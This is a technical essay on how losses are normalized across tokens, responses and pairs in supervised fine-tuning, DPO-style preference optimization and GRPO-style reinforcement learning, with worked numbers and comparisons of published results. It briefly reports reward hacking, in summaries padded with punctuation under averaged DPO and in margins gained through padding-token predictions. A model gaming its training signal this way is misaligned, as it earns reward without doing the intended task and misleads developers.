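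Quality weights do not remove the effect of length either. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* describes an SFT set of more than 20 million instructions and 10 billion tokens, or roughly 500 tokens per example. The loss for each example is the sum of the token losses in the response, multiplied by a quality weight between 0 and 1. A response's total weight is therefore its quality weight times its length. A 1,000-token answer with a quality weight of 0.3 counts ten times as much as a 30-token answer with a quality weight of 1.

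### Updates with different numbers of tokens

The formula above sets the weights within one update. The weights across updates also depend on whether the program divides by each update's total. Suppose one update has 20,000 loss tokens and the next has 60,000. With the token mean, their gradients are similar in size, so each token in the smaller update counts three times as much as each token in the larger one. A plain sum gives every token the same weight, but makes the larger update's gradient three times as large.

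Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned two models with Tülu 3's summed loss and learning rate, wrongly state in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that summing prevents the scale of the loss from fluctuating with the lengths in the batch. If the average loss per token is 1.2, the sums for the two updates above are 24,000 and 72,000, while the token mean is 1.2 both times. Summing keeps the weight of each token constant, but the loss still rises and falls with the number of tokens, so anyone who trains with a sum should log the token mean as well.

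The same problem can arise with square-root weights if the denominator is wrong. Bie and colleagues' formula multiplies the summed loss of each response by 1/√n, where n is the number of masked tokens the model has to fill in, and divides the total by the sum of the 1/√n factors. If every response has the same length, the factors cancel and the result is the average summed loss per response. A batch of 1,000-token responses then has about 100 times the loss of a batch of 10-token responses, although the weights within each batch are still correct. Youtu-VL 2.0 avoids the problem by dividing by the total weight of all tokens in the update, which is the sum of √n over the responses.

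**Gradient clipping.** Many programs set the clipping limit at a length of 1 to keep a single unusual batch from doing much damage. A summed loss pushes nearly every gradient past that limit. For the two updates above, suppose the gradient of the average loss has a length of 0.5 in both:

| Loss | Gradient lengths before clipping | After clipping | Weight of a token in the smaller update relative to one in the larger |
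|---|---|---|---|
| Token mean | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 |
| Sum | 10,000 and 30,000 | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| Sum divided by 40,000 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 1 |

With the usual clipping limit, a plain sum therefore gives the same relative weights as the token mean. Clipping also no longer protects against unusual batches, because it clips every batch. Developers can raise the limit or, more simply, divide the sum by a constant close to the typical number of tokens per update. Song and colleagues divided by about 9,217 in their speech experiments, with a clipping limit of 1.

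Adam changes each weight by the learning rate times a running average of the gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. A constant factor in the gradient therefore mostly cancels out.

Differences between neighboring updates do not cancel like this. With the Adam settings in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, the two averages mainly cover the last 10 and 20 updates. Without clipping, an update of 60,000 tokens adds about three times as much to the first average as an update of 20,000, while both are divided by nearly the same number. But if responses gradually lengthen over hundreds of updates, the second average has time to adjust. Steps then stay about the same size while covering more tokens, so each token counts for less, as it would under the token mean. A sum therefore gives equal weight only to tokens in updates that are fairly close together.

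With large random batches, these differences are small. If response lengths vary as widely as example lengths do in ShareGPT4o, the number of loss tokens in a batch of 128 examples varies by only about 9%. Song and colleagues repeated their test of grouping similar lengths with two other ways of converting speech to tokens, which reduced the relative spread in the lengths of the pieces from 31% to 8% and 3%. When the loss was averaged over each batch, grouping in the first epoch changed perplexity by 0.001 and 0.015, compared with 0.175 in the original test. The choice of denominator matters mainly when batches are small, grouped by length or filled to a token budget.

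Lambert and colleagues write that switching to a summed loss requires adjusting the learning rate. If 128 responses have 300 loss tokens each, the sum is 38,400 times the token mean, so plain gradient descent would need a learning rate 38,400 times smaller to produce the same step. Under Adam the factor cancels, which is consistent with the modest rate they chose. Their 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter model is half the rate used for OLMo 2's SFT, whose loss is an average per micro-batch.

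They still had good reason to search for a new learning rate, because the repair changed the relative weights of long and short responses. This changed the gradient's direction, so the old learning rate might no longer suit it. A fixed gradient-clipping limit also affects a summed loss differently from an averaged one. Adam adds a small constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which matters less when gradients are large. The experiments do not separate these causes. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the search led to a lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

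Bielik's developers instead multiply the learning rate by the square root of T/B, where T is the number of tokens in the current batch and B is a baseline, so a batch with four times as many tokens gets twice the learning rate. In the earlier example, combining this with the token mean would make a token in the 20,000-token update count 1.7 times as much as one in the 60,000-token update, rather than three times.

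The rule's stated aim is to give each instruction a consistent influence, but it cannot fully achieve this because it scales the whole update, leaving the balance between short and long instructions in the same batch unchanged. Bielik's developers also pack examples into rows of up to 8,192 tokens, which keeps the total number of tokens nearly constant. The rule can therefore make much difference only if T counts loss tokens alone, since their number still varies between packed rows.

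## Preference optimization: sums, averages and pairs

In SFT, the divisor affects how much each response counts, but the loss is always a weighted sum of the same token losses. DPO instead computes a log-probability for each whole response in a pair, then passes the difference between them through a nonlinear function. Dividing the log-probabilities by response length before that step changes the objective itself.

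### Why DPO needs a sum

DPO scores each response by its log-ratio, which is its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the frozen reference model. If r_c is the log-ratio of the chosen response and r_r that of the rejected one, the loss defined by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

−log σ(β × (r_c − r_r))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a positive constant, 0.1 by default in their experiments. The product β × (r_c − r_r) is the margin. Training starts with two identical models, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. The gradient contains the factor σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 and approaches 0 as the margin grows. The model therefore learns little from pairs that it already separates clearly.

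The formula comes from the reinforcement learning problem of maximizing the reward minus a penalty of β times the log-ratio. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward. The rescaling factor is the same for both responses to a prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it. The derivation uses the probability of a whole response, whose logarithm is a sum over tokens.

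DPO uses the sum of log p over a response's tokens, but a pretraining loss function returns the average of −log p. If a developer calls it on one response and flips the sign, the result is the response's log-probability divided by its length. This raises no error, because the DPO loss function takes one number per response, whether that number is a sum or an average.

The mistake also changes the effect of β. With sums, when one response's reward exceeds another's by β, the optimal policy's odds of producing the first rather than the second are e times the reference model's, whatever their lengths. With averages, the same reward gap makes their average log-ratios per token differ by 1. If both responses have L tokens, averaging with strength β is the same as summing with strength β/L. For two 300-token responses, a β of 0.1 acts like 0.00033, and the pull toward the reference model almost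 disappears.

### A short chosen response and a long rejected one

Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 600, and training has moved each token's log-probability by 0.1 in the desired direction. The summed log-ratios are +2 and −60. With a β of 0.1, the margin is 6.2, and about 97% of it comes from the rejected response. The gradient factor has fallen to 0.002, so the model has almost stopped learning from the pair. Yet each token of the chosen response is only about 11% more likely than before. With averages, the log-ratios are +0.1 and −0.1, the margin is 0.02 and the factor is still 0.495.

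The table shows the margin and then the gradient factor for this case and two others:

| Change in each token's log-probability | Sum, β = 0.1 | Average, β = 0.1 | Average, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen +0.1, rejected −0.1 | 6.2; 0.002 | 0.02; 0.495 | 1.0; 0.27 |
| Both −0.1 | 5.8; 0.003 | 0; 0.5 | 0; 0.5 |
| Both +0.1 | −5.8; 0.997 | 0; 0.5 | 0; 0.5 |

In the second row, the summed loss is low even though the chosen response has become less likely. DPO tends to do something similar in practice. Lambert writes that training lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected one more. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the margin usually grows because the rejected response becomes less likely, not because the chosen one becomes more likely. This happens especially easily when the rejected response is long, as when a short refusal is preferred over a long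 harmful answer.

The middle column shows the result of averaging by accident while keeping the usual β. The loss is 0.683, barely below its starting value, and the factor hardly shrinks. To reach a margin of 6.2, the average log-ratios would have to differ by 62 per token. Adam largely cancels the gradient's small scale, so the model keeps moving away from the reference with little to slow it down. The run can look healthy because the share of correctly ordered pairs can still rise.

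Averaging also affects tokens that the two responses share. If both start with the same ten tokens, the summed loss does not change the probability of those tokens, because the push up from the chosen response exactly cancels the push down from the rejected one. With averages, the push up has a weight of 1/20 and the push down has a weight of 1/600, so the shared opening becomes more likely. If the chosen response were longer, the opening would become less likely, even though it is part of the preferred answer.

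### Averaging on purpose

Some methods deliberately average token log-probabilities, with a β chosen to match. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac et al., 2024) derives a length-normalized version of DPO. It replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, solves the same reinforcement learning problem and then reverses the replacement. The resulting loss is DPO's with each log-ratio divided by the length of its response.

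They tested it by training Llama-2-7B to summarize Reddit posts and scoring the summaries with a reward model. The best β was 0.1 for sums and 3 for averages. This thirtyfold difference roughly fits the β/L rule, since the summaries were about 35 to 70 tokens long. Both versions ended with similar rewards. During the first one and a half passes over the data, averaging gave higher rewards for summaries of the same length, but later it led to more reward hacking, with summaries that ended in long strings of punctuation.

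In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) also removed the reference model. SimPO scores a response by β times its average log-probability and requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by a fixed margin, γ. They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5. They use the average partly because it is close to what guides generation. After DPO training, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability in almost half of the pairs that DPO's own score ranked correctly.

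Without a reference model, summing token log-probabilities favors short responses, because every additional token lowers the total. When the chosen response is longer, the model has to raise that response's probability a great deal to compensate. Meng and colleagues tested this by removing the averaging from SimPO. The model produced long, repetitive text, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for length, fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%. The result doesn't carry over directly to DPO, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability already offsets much of the effect of length.

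A method's name doesn't always tell you whether it sums or averages. IPO, another preference method, penalizes the squared difference between r_c − r_r and a target of 1/(2τ), where τ is a constant. If τ is 0.1, the target is 5, whether r_c and r_r are sums over the response or averages per token. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that the original IPO paper tested only simple choice problems and did not discuss averaging. Hugging Face's code averages, and its documentation attributes this to the paper, while Meng and colleagues write the formula with sums. Two published results for "IPO" may therefore come from different objectives.

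### How well averaging works

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert and colleagues compared these losses on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, starting from an early SFT model. The runs below used the same learning rate:

| Loss | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
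| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |

Lambert and colleagues concluded that length-normalized DPO works best, and their final recipe uses it with a β of 5, one pass over the data and 128 pairs per update. But they tried six settings for the normalized version and ran ordinary DPO only once, with three passes. With three passes and the same learning rate, the best normalized run was only 0.5 points ahead of ordinary DPO. Reducing the passes from three to one improved the normalized version by 3.9 points at a β of 5, and might have helped ordinary DPO as well. The comparison supports the recipe, but it doesn't show that averages are better than sums.

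It does show how much β matters. Lowering β from 10 to 2 reduced the score by 8.4 points, leaving the model far worse than before preference training. A developer who averages by accident and keeps DPO's usual β of 0.1 would be using a value 20 times lower still.

Lambert and colleagues also expected averaging to reduce length bias, the tendency of human and AI judges to prefer longer answers. Most popular preference datasets now rely on AI judges, and the November 2026 edition of Lambert's book still lists length bias among their known problems. Developers can add to this bias through their choice of responses. For Olmo 3, the chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion. If one model usually writes longer answers, length alone will often identify the preferred response.

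The summed loss can amplify a preference for long responses, because a longer response contributes more to the gradient. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and average log-probability on held-out data. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with averaging. However, SimPO's answers were almost the same length as DPO's in one setting and up to 26% longer in others. Averaging removes the extra weight of long responses, but the model can still learn that the judge prefers them.

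R-DPO instead keeps the sums and adds a term to the margin that depends on the difference in length between the two responses. In the same experiments, its length-corrected win rate differed from DPO's by −0.6 to +2.3 points across four settings, while SimPO's was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. SimPO also adds a target margin and drops the reference model, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

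### Dividing by the number of pairs

DPO produces one loss per pair, so the natural average over an update is the total loss divided by the number of pairs. If every micro-batch holds the same number of pairs, averaging the micro-batch averages, as the pretraining code does, gives exactly this value, even when the responses differ in length.

Applying the token-count fix for SFT to preference pairs would produce incorrect gradients. Suppose two ranks hold one pair each, one with 620 tokens and the other with 80. If the program weights each rank's average loss by its share of the tokens, the pairs get 89% and 11% of the weight instead of half each. If it adds up the pair losses and divides by the total number of tokens, the pairs keep equal weights, but the gradient is 350 times too small. Dividing by tokens also makes updates with longer responses count for less.

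Fireworks AI therefore divides by the number of sequences in its ready-made DPO recipe. Its SDK divides by the number of loss tokens by default, so customers who write their own DPO loop have to change the setting. A program that counts the two responses in each pair separately has a divisor twice as large, but this doesn't change the relative weights of the pairs.

If micro-batches hold different numbers of pairs, the program still has to count the pairs across the whole update. Otherwise it makes the same mean-of-means error as in SFT, with pairs in place of tokens.

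Weighting every pair equally is not always desirable. Djuhera and colleagues checked several open preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the model's ranking matched the stated preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches are probably the reward model's errors, but DPO gives doubtful pairs the same nominal weight as clear ones. Lambert describes variants that use a reward model's scores to treat pairs differently.

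### Adding a likelihood term

Because DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, some methods add an ordinary SFT loss on that response, multiplied by a constant λ. The combined loss for an update with P pairs and N_c tokens in the chosen responses could be

(sum of pair losses) / P + λ × (sum of token losses on chosen responses) / N_c

The second term is a mean over the tokens in the chosen responses, so N_c must count only those tokens. For the pair with a 20-token chosen response and a 600-token rejected one, counting both would make the term 31 times too small. Dividing the whole formula by a single number would give either the pair loss or the likelihood term the wrong scale.

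Methods differ in how they scale this likelihood term. According to Meng and colleagues' overview, CPO and SLiC-HF sum the token losses of each chosen response, while ORPO averages them. RRHF averages when it ranks responses but sums in the likelihood term. Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens, β is 0.1 and λ is 1. At the start of training, DPO raises the log-probability of each of these tokens with a weight of 0.05. A summed likelihood term adds a weight of 1 per token, 20 times DPO's weight, while an averaged one adds 0.0033, about a fifteenth of DPO's weight. A value of λ copied from one method to another can therefore be wrong by a factor equal to the response's length.

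ORPO's likelihood term first averages over the tokens in each response, so dividing both parts of the loss by the number of pairs is correct. Fireworks AI uses this setting for ORPO.

The extra likelihood term can protect skills that preference training would otherwise damage. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before preference training. It scored 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO, but 64.6% to 67.4% after the four methods with a likelihood term. However, those four had win rates of only 26.9% to 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3% for DPO. The protection also isn't reliable, since RRHF, one of the four, lowered another model's mathematics score from 28.1% to 4.8%.

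### Mismatches with the reference model

The log-ratio between the policy and the reference model should measure only what training has changed. Any other difference in how the two models' log-probabilities are calculated also enters the loss, and it grows with response length when the log-probabilities are summed over tokens.

One source of such differences is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. The reference model normally runs without it. Suppose dropout lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.02 on average. Before the first update, the pair with 20 and 600 tokens then has log-ratios of −0.4 and −12, so the margin is already 1.16 instead of 0, and the gradient factor is 0.24 instead of 0.5. With per-token averages, the two errors would cancel, leaving only random noise.

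EasyDeL, an open-source training library, turns dropout off by default in its DPO trainer. Lambert and colleagues also turn it off in reward-model and reinforcement learning training, partly to compare the trained and reference models accurately. Developers who train a LoRA adapter should also check its separate dropout setting.

To save memory, programs often compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and reuse them throughout training. The reference model may therefore have processed a response in a different batch, with a different amount of padding, than the model being trained. Some programs also process chosen and rejected responses separately instead of padding them all to a common length. Lambert and colleagues tried both techniques and found nearly identical training losses, as expected when the padding mask and position numbers are correct. If either is wrong, the padding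 errors described earlier enter the log-ratio.

Stored values also depend on the exact tokens. Suppose the program truncated responses to 2,048 tokens when it stored the values, but later truncates them to 1,024. For a 1,500-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token, the stored sum is −1,500 and the new sum is −1,024, so the log-ratio starts at +476 instead of 0.

Including padding tokens in the sum is harder to notice. In a row of 600 positions, a 20-token response has 580 padding tokens. At the start of training, both models give these tokens the same log-probabilities, so they cancel and the loss is still 0.693. During training, the model being trained can increase the margin by changing how it predicts padding, without learning anything about the two answers.

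## Dividing the reinforcement learning loss by response length

Popular reinforcement learning code has long divided each response's loss by its number of tokens. In SFT, this division favors short answers. In reinforcement learning, its effect depends on the sign of the advantage, so it favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the incorrect ones.

### The gradient for a whole response

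Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes the response y, and R(y) the reward for it. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible responses. Only π depends on the model's weights, so the gradient is

Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The two sides are equal because ∇log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y). The right side is an average over the model's own responses, so a program can estimate it by generating some. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its n tokens, so each sampled response contributes

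R(y) × (∇log p₁ + ∇log p₂ + … + ∇log pₙ)

The reward multiplies a plain sum, and nothing divides by n.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because the sum of π(y) ∇log π(y) over all responses y is the gradient of their total probability, which is zero because that total is always 1. The difference R − b is called the advantage. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, including the reward of the response being scored. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, compared with using the mean of the other responses, this only multiplies the advantage by a constant, which is 15/16 in a group of 16.

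Summing the loss over tokens without dividing by response length does not favor long responses, even though 1,000 tokens contribute ten times as many terms as 100. Suppose the model has made a mistake that it will not recover from, and can either stop at 100 tokens or continue to 1,000. Both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1, so the token that ends the response and the token that continues it get the same weight. Their probabilities have to add up to 1, so pushing both down equally has no effect, on average, on whether the model stops or continues.

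### The masked average in the code

Here is the usual calculation in simplified form, where `mask` is the loss mask, followed by the replacement that Liu and colleagues propose:

```
# average over the response's own tokens
loss = (token_loss * mask).sum(-1) / mask.sum(-1)

# constant normalizer
loss = (token_loss * mask).sum(-1) / MAX_TOKENS
```

In both versions, the program then averages over the responses. MAX_TOKENS is the maximum response length and stays the same throughout training.

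Liu and colleagues found the first version in five open-source codebases: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five used it for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate each token's advantage. Liu and colleagues write the PPO objective as a sum over tokens, so the code already differed from the formula before GRPO existed.

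Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit of dividing by response length comes from pretraining, where every row fills the same context length, so `loss.mean(-1)` divides by a constant and keeps the numbers in a convenient range. In reinforcement learning, the same average divides by the length of each response, which varies. They call this explanation speculative and do not trace the history of the code. It is plausible, but programmers could also have written a masked average because it is the obvious way to ignore padding.

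GRPO's published formula includes a factor of 1/n, so a GRPO program that divides the loss by response length follows its stated objective. A PPO program that does the same has a bug if its stated objective is an undivided sum. However, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, includes the division in PPO's objective as well.

At least three of the five projects have since moved away from dividing the loss by response length. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for TRL's version of GRPO, gives a formula without that division and cites the length bias as the reason. verl and OpenRLHF's reinforcement learning trainer now default to the token mean.

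### Short right answers and long wrong ones

Here are the weights for responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens whose advantages are equal in size:

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, plain sum | Weight per token, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +1 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −1 | −0.001 |

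Dividing by response length makes the update reinforce each token of the short right answer ten times as strongly as each token of the long right answer, and penalize each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token of the short wrong answer.

In the earlier example, where the model has already gone wrong, the stopping token now gets a weight of −0.01 and the continuing token −0.001. These no longer cancel, so the model learns to continue. If it has already found the right answer, both weights are positive and it learns to stop.

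For a fixed baseline b, the divided update maximizes the expected value of (R − b)/n. Suppose a quarter of the responses are right, so b is 0.25. A right answer then scores 0.0075 at 100 tokens and 0.00075 at 1,000, while a wrong answer scores −0.0025 and −0.00025. The baseline no longer drops out, because b/n depends on the response. It is also why padding a wrong answer raises its score, because with a baseline of zero, wrong answers would score zero at any length.

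### What happened to wrong answers in training

The bias attracted attention because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. Its responses grew longer throughout training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argued that GRPO's formula could explain part of the growth.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares two training runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, using questions from the MATH dataset and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. One run used GRPO. The other used Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides the loss by a constant instead of the response length and no longer divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. Under GRPO they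 kept growing even when the reward's improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy did not suffer.

The experiment changed two things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of length. The rewards' standard deviation is 0.5 if half of 16 responses are right and 0.24 if only one is, so dividing by it about doubles the harder question's weight relative to the easier one. Hard questions tend to produce long wrong answers, so this division could also have affected their length. *Tricks or Traps?* found that removing it made training on easy problems more stable, because the rewards there were almost all the same and the standard deviation was close to zero.

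Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, saw a similar pattern in Countdown, a task where the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They also used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under GRPO, right answers became slightly longer, while wrong answers first shortened and then lengthened substantially. When they trained only on right answers, both kinds stayed at similar lengths. This shows that training on wrong answers affects response length, but they did not run GRPO without the division, so it does not show that the division is responsible. The number of wrong answers also fell during training, and the remaining ones probably came from harder problems, which take longer to work through.

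Liu and colleagues' measurements suggest that the bias explains only part of the growth in R1-Zero's response length. They compared its responses to 500 MATH questions with those of the pretrained model it came from, leaving out truncated responses. The average length grew about eightfold for both right answers (from 621 to 4,965 characters) and wrong ones (from 1,039 to 8,206). If dividing by length were the main cause, wrong answers should have grown much faster than right ones, although a model that can't tell in advance whether it will be right may lengthen both.

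### Other denominators

Suppose a group has G responses, of which k are correct. For response i, let nᵢ be its length and Sᵢ the sum of its token terms, each multiplied by the advantage. S₊ and n₊ are the totals of Sᵢ and nᵢ over the responses with a positive advantage, and S₋ and n₋ are the totals over those with a negative advantage. L is a constant.

| Method | Objective for one group |
|---|---|
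| GRPO (sequence mean) | (S₁/n₁ + … + S_G/n_G) / G |
| DAPO (token mean) | (S₁ + … + S_G) / (n₁ + … + n_G) |
| Dr. GRPO (constant normalizer) | (S₁ + … + S_G) / (G × L) |
| Balanced Aggregation | (k/G) × S₊/n₊ + ((G − k)/G) × S₋/n₋ |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO for long reasoning. Its developers objected that the sequence mean gives each token of a long response little influence, so the model learns too little from good long solutions and is penalized too little for bad ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed the last method, which takes separate token means for right and wrong answers, then weights each mean by the number of responses in its group.

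Consider a group with right answers of 100 and 300 tokens and wrong answers of 600 and 1,000. The advantages are +1 and −1, and L is 2,000. The middle columns show the size of each token's weight in ten-thousandths:

| Method | Right, 100 | Right, 300 | Wrong, 600 | Wrong, 1,000 | Total weight, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | 25 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 50 : 50 |
| Token mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 : 80 |
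| Constant normalizer | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 20 : 80 |
| Balanced Aggregation | 12.5 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 50 : 50 |

Within one group, the token mean and the constant normalizer differ only by a common factor. But the token mean still has a slight length bias, as noted in Hugging Face's manual, because a response's own length is part of the denominator. Suppose the other 15 responses in a group have 15,000 tokens in total. Each token of a wrong response has a weight of 1/15,100 if the response is 100 tokens long, and 1/16,000 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The shorter response is therefore penalized 6% more per token, compared with ten times as much under the sequence mean.

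The constant normalizer removes even this trace. Its value only scales the gradient, and Adam mostly cancels that scaling, but the value has to stay fixed during training. If a developer sets it to the response cap and doubles the cap halfway through training, the same response then produces a gradient half as large.

Balanced Aggregation keeps some of the original length bias. If only one response in a group is correct, n₊ is that response's length, and each of its tokens gets a weight of 1/(G × n), as in GRPO. The method therefore still favors short correct responses on hard questions, where correct responses are rare.

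### Balancing right and wrong answers

When rewards are either 0 or 1, GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the group. The sequence mean weights each response only by its advantage, so right and wrong answers balance. Huang and colleagues show that the token mean also multiplies the weight of each set of answers by its average length. In the example above, the right answers average 200 tokens and the wrong ones 800, so the wrong answers get four times as much total weight.

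The plain sum from the derivation has the same imbalance, which Huang and colleagues call a bias. The imbalance is harmless in expectation, as a baseline is, because adding the same amount to every token's advantage does not change the average gradient. But an update with a few responses is a noisy estimate of that average. If four fifths of the weight pushes probabilities down, the noise can be large, and several updates on the same responses can compound it. The imbalance is therefore better understood as a possible source of instability than as a wrong objective.

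In Huang and colleagues' runs, the logged loss drifted far above zero under the token mean but stayed near zero under the other two methods. They take this as confirmation of their analysis. It does confirm that wrong answers were longer, because before the weights change, the loss equals minus the average advantage over all tokens, or +0.6 in the example. But the loss would be the same whether or not the update helped the model.

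In *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer more direct evidence of instability. They also found that wrong answers were longer and dominated the gradient under DAPO's token mean. Small random changes to the advantages then grew into large deviations during training. When they also loosened the limit on how far an update may lower a token's probability, the model's output lost its variety and became shorter.

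Their fix keeps the denominator but calculates the advantage from the mean and standard deviation of the reward over tokens instead of responses. In the example, 400 of the 2,000 tokens belong to correct answers, so the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Each token in a correct answer gets an advantage of +2 and each token in a wrong answer gets −0.5, so the totals are +800 and −800 and cancel. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method scored 50.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.0 for DAPO and 45.3 for GRPO. But it also changes the sampling temperature, the clipping and the weights of individual tokens, so the gain can't be attributed to the new advantages alone.

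### Which average works best

Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and changed only the averaging. Each update used 128 prompts with 16 responses each, and each run lasted 500 updates. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks, first at its peak and then at the end of training:

| Training data and model | Sequence mean | Token mean | Balanced Aggregation |
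|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8; 34.5 | 36.0; 33.6 | 36.3; 34.2 |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5; 44.8 | 48.8; 43.6 | 49.3; 47.0 |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1; 31.7 | 35.4; 32.9 | 34.2; 33.2 |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1; 46.1 | 48.4; 43.5 | 48.8; 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation had the highest accuracy in five of these eight comparisons. Huang and colleagues also measured how many problems each model solved at least once in eight attempts, and Balanced Aggregation scored highest on that measure in five of eight comparisons too. It did worst relative to the token mean with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Polaris, where the token mean beat it in three of the four comparisons. With Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, it ended at 55.5% of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, below the sequence mean (57.3%) and the token mean (55.6%).

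Balanced Aggregation's clearest advantage is that its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points between its peak and the end of training, compared with up to 5.2 for the token mean. But most of the other differences are around a point or less, and the results have no error ranges, so they don't establish a general ranking.

Huang and colleagues attribute the results to response lengths. The token mean should do better when lengths vary widely, because the sequence mean then underweights long responses the most. The sequence mean should do better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. They conclude that the token mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose response lengths varied more, and that the sequence mean suits Qwen3-1.7B, which had the larger length gap between wrong and right answers. The table supports this only loosely, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended higher with the sequence mean on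 DAPO-17k, and Qwen3-1.7B peaked higher with the token mean on Polaris.

*Tricks or Traps?* found a similar split but explained it differently. It compared the two means on a pretrained-only version and a post-trained version of Qwen3-8B. With the token mean, the pretrained-only version learned faster and reached a higher accuracy, especially on hard problems. For the post-trained version, the sequence mean was better on most datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model already reasons reliably, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or even harmful.

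Both explanations fit both studies, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a pretrained model and Qwen3-1.7B is a post-trained one. Telling the explanations apart would require comparing a pretrained and a post-trained model whose response lengths have the same distribution. Until someone does this, a result from one kind of model is weak evidence about the other, and the theoretically unbiased choice may not give the best scores.

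### A division hidden in an exponent

PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. If the ratio of the two has already moved past a limit in the direction of the update, the program clips it, and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses a single ratio for the whole response:

s = (π_new(y) / π_old(y))^(1/n)

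The objective is the average of s × A over the group, where A is the advantage. It has no visible division by length, but the exponent puts one into the gradient:

s × A × (1/n) × (∇log p₁ + … + ∇log pₙ)

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that clipping makes the length bias worse in GSPO. GSPO clips whole responses, so it removes far more tokens than GRPO does. Developers also often set the upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one, in this case 0.0025 above and 0.002 below. The upper limit applies to right answers and the lower limit to wrong ones, so clipping discards more wrong answers. The remaining gradient comes mostly from right answers, where dividing by length favors shorter responses.

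In their comparison on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model for images and text, responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO, with all other settings the same. This fits the argument, but they report no GSPO run with equal limits, which would have tested the role of clipping directly. The training data also matter, since responses grew under GSPO too when they added a set of harder mathematics problems.

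Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the 1/n:

| Model | Average score, GSPO | Average score, LUSPO | Response length, GSPO | Response length, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 37.3 | 41.3 | 2,611 | 3,940 |
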